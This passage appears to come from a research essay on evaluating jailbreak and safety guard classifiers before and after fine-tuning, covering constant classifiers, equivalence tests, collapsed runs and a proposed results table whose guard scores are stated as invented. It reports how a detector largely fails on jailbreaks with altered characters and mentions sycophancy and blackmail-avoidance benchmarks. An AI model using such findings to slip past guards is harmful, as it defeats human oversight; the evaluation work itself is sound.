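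The check on the second task applies only if, before anyone applies the method, the model has a gap more than two standard errors above zero and its accuracy is not at the floor or ceiling in either setting. Otherwise, the card records "N/A", which never counts as a pass. Konrad and colleagues considered allowing a pass with a caveat when no suitable second task exists, but rejected it because it would count missing evidence as success.

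They applied the rule to AC-AdamW, the method that came closest to passing in their audit of 46 cells. On the second task, which tests whether a model tells users what they want to hear, the untreated model had an accuracy of 0.000 on test-like prompts in every run. They recorded N/A, which they described as missing evidence, not evidence that the method fails to transfer. A second task with a usable baseline would settle whether it does. No cell in the audit passed all four checks, and many lacked the data for at least one.

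The rule suits guard C better than it suits AC-AdamW. C starts with no ability, so it has none to lose, whereas the untreated model in the audit had a gap of about 0.5, which could have shrunk substantially. The measured reductions were only 1 to 6 points, within the noise, which could count as weak evidence against AC-AdamW. Konrad and colleagues also scored another method, SafeLoRA, as failing to transfer to the same second task, and it isn't clear why the floor didn't rule out that comparison too. Most of their evidence comes from one 2-billion-parameter model, and none of it concerns guards.

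Tests of equivalence need this kind of entry condition as well. Singh calculates how many items a benchmark needs to show that two models' accuracies differ by less than a margin $m$, assuming that they don't really differ:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2 p_d,$$

where $p_d$ is the share of items that only one of the two models gets right. The constants correspond to a 5% error rate and 80% power. With a margin of 2 points and a typical $p_d$ of 0.12, the test needs 1,855 items. If a guard gives every input the same label before and after adaptation, $p_d$ is 0 and so is $n$. The guard that has nothing to preserve is therefore the easiest to certify.

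Even in real data, it can be unclear why two models agree on every item. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons Singh collected between a compressed model and its original, the two models had identical accuracy. In 128 of those, they got different items right. In the other 17, the compressed model could be an excellent copy of the original, or both could be constant classifiers, and only their outputs would show which.

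"Not assessable" should describe only a guard's robustness, because as an overall label it would be too neutral for a useless guard. C's balanced accuracy of 0.50 stays in the table, so anyone choosing a guard can see that it doesn't work.

### Hard cases

A nearly constant classifier can score significantly above the 0.50 floor and still have too small a lead for an equivalence test to be informative. Llama-3.1-8B's balanced accuracy on R-Judge is 0.52 with a standard error of about 0.006, so it passes the two-standard-error rule, and Wang and colleagues kept it in their comparisons. But in an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, an adaptation could remove nearly all of that 0.02 lead and still appear harmless. A guard should enter such a test only if its lead over the floor is several times the margin. The exact multiple is arbitrary, so the researchers should fix it in advance and also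 show the average under a second cutoff.

When a classifier's labels are constant but its margins are still useful, its results under the old threshold and under a new one should be considered separately. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) calls this failure a calibration collapse. If that is what happened to D, its loss of 0.32 is real for anyone who keeps the old threshold. If a new threshold, chosen on separate data, would bring D back to 0.80, the loss is 0.02 for users who can reset it. The estimand's definition should include the threshold policy, and if D gets a new threshold, A and B should too.

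Collapse can also affect one training run out of many. Suppose researchers fine-tune a guard with ten random seeds, and nine runs average 0.80 while one collapses to 0.50. Reporting the median instead of the mean would hide the collapse. Whichever they report, they also need to give the number of collapsed runs. But one collapse in ten is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%, so the count is a poor guide to how often users should expect a collapse.

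A company that tests every run before release would discard the collapsed one, so the average over the nine good runs is the right estimate of how its released model will perform, even though those runs were selected by their results. The comparison is fair only if the same test applies to every method and the report gives the number of discarded runs, since each one requires another round of training. Seeds can also matter when no run collapses. In Singh's experiment, drawing a new random sample of the text used to tune two compression methods reversed their order in five of eight comparisons.

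A guard may give the same output for every prompt on one benchmark but not on others. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* tested PromptGuard, a small jailbreak detector, on three sets of prompts. The shares of safe prompts it flagged on the first and third sets are calculated here from precision, recall and the base rate.

| Test set | Always-unsafe F1 | PromptGuard F1 | Unsafe flagged | Safe flagged |
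|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jailbreaks | 0.697 | 0.703 | 99.1% | about 96% |
| Jailbreaks from new sources | 0.985 | 0.984 | 100.0% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks with altered characters | 0.697 | 0.085 | 4.5% | about 2% |

PromptGuard flagged nearly everything on the first two sets and almost nothing on the third. Its recall fell from 99.1% on ordinary jailbreaks to 4.5% on altered ones. This drop overstates its loss of robustness, because it could barely distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones even on the first set, where its balanced accuracy was about 0.52, compared with 0.51 on the third. On the second set, its accuracy was not significantly different from Mamba-GPU's ($p = 0.076$), although Mamba-GPU passed 58% of the safe prompts and PromptGuard passed none. Only 100 prompts in that set were safe, so they barely affected the test.

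Researchers should therefore apply the rule to each guard's result on each benchmark, not to the guard as a whole. But the guards' averages then cover different benchmarks. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem because some models lacked results on some benchmarks. They used every available model for their main analysis, then repeated it on the 18 models with complete results. After adjusting for general knowledge, the correlation between InjecAgent scores and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios was 0.28 with 21 models and 0.47 with 18. Reporting both figures shows readers how much the correlation depends on which models are included.

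### What a results table should report

Six entries would let readers check the decision and make a different one:

- **Floor.** Give the score of the better constant classifier on each benchmark. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* has a column for the F1 of always giving the positive label, which ranges from 0.150 on its toxicity task to 0.985 on jailbreaks from new sources.
- **Coverage.** Give the share of readable outputs and explain how the scoring code treats the rest. *GuardReasoner* (2025), for example, counts a prompt as harmful if a commercial model refuses to process it. The choice can matter a great deal. The bounds that Wang and colleagues calculated for Llama-3.1-8B's robustness on InjecAgent run from 12.3% to 73.7%, because only 116 of its 300 outputs were valid.
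- **Margin spread.** Give the standard deviation of the margins and the number of distinct values, so that readers can tell a constant margin from a constant label.
- **State before and after adaptation.** Name both states, because a change of 0.00 could describe a stable guard or one that never worked.
- **Cause.** Say whether the fault lies in the evaluation, the model or neither as far as anyone could tell, and describe the check that supports this.
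- **Averages.** Give the average with and without each excluded cell, and the number of collapses.

For the four guards, the table might look like this. The coverage, margins and causes are invented, like the scores.

| Guard | Balanced accuracy (floor 0.50) | Coverage | Margin SD (distinct values) | State | Cause | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 → 0.78 | 100% → 99% | 4.1 (498) → 3.6 (495) | working → working | none | −0.07 |
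| B | 0.80 → 0.76 | 100% → 100% | 3.2 (497) → 2.9 (496) | working → working | none | −0.04 |
| C | 0.50 → 0.50 | 100% → 100% | 0 (1) → 0 (1) | constant → constant | model; same result with the developer's code | not assessable |
| D | 0.82 → 0.50 | 100% → 100% | 3.7 (499) → 0.1 (412) | working → constant | fine-tuning; inputs logged and correct | −0.32 |

Below it, the researchers would report a mean change of −0.143 over the three guards that worked before fine-tuning, one of which collapsed, and −0.108 over all four. They could add the −0.055 for A and B if they label it the loss among guards that still worked after fine-tuning.
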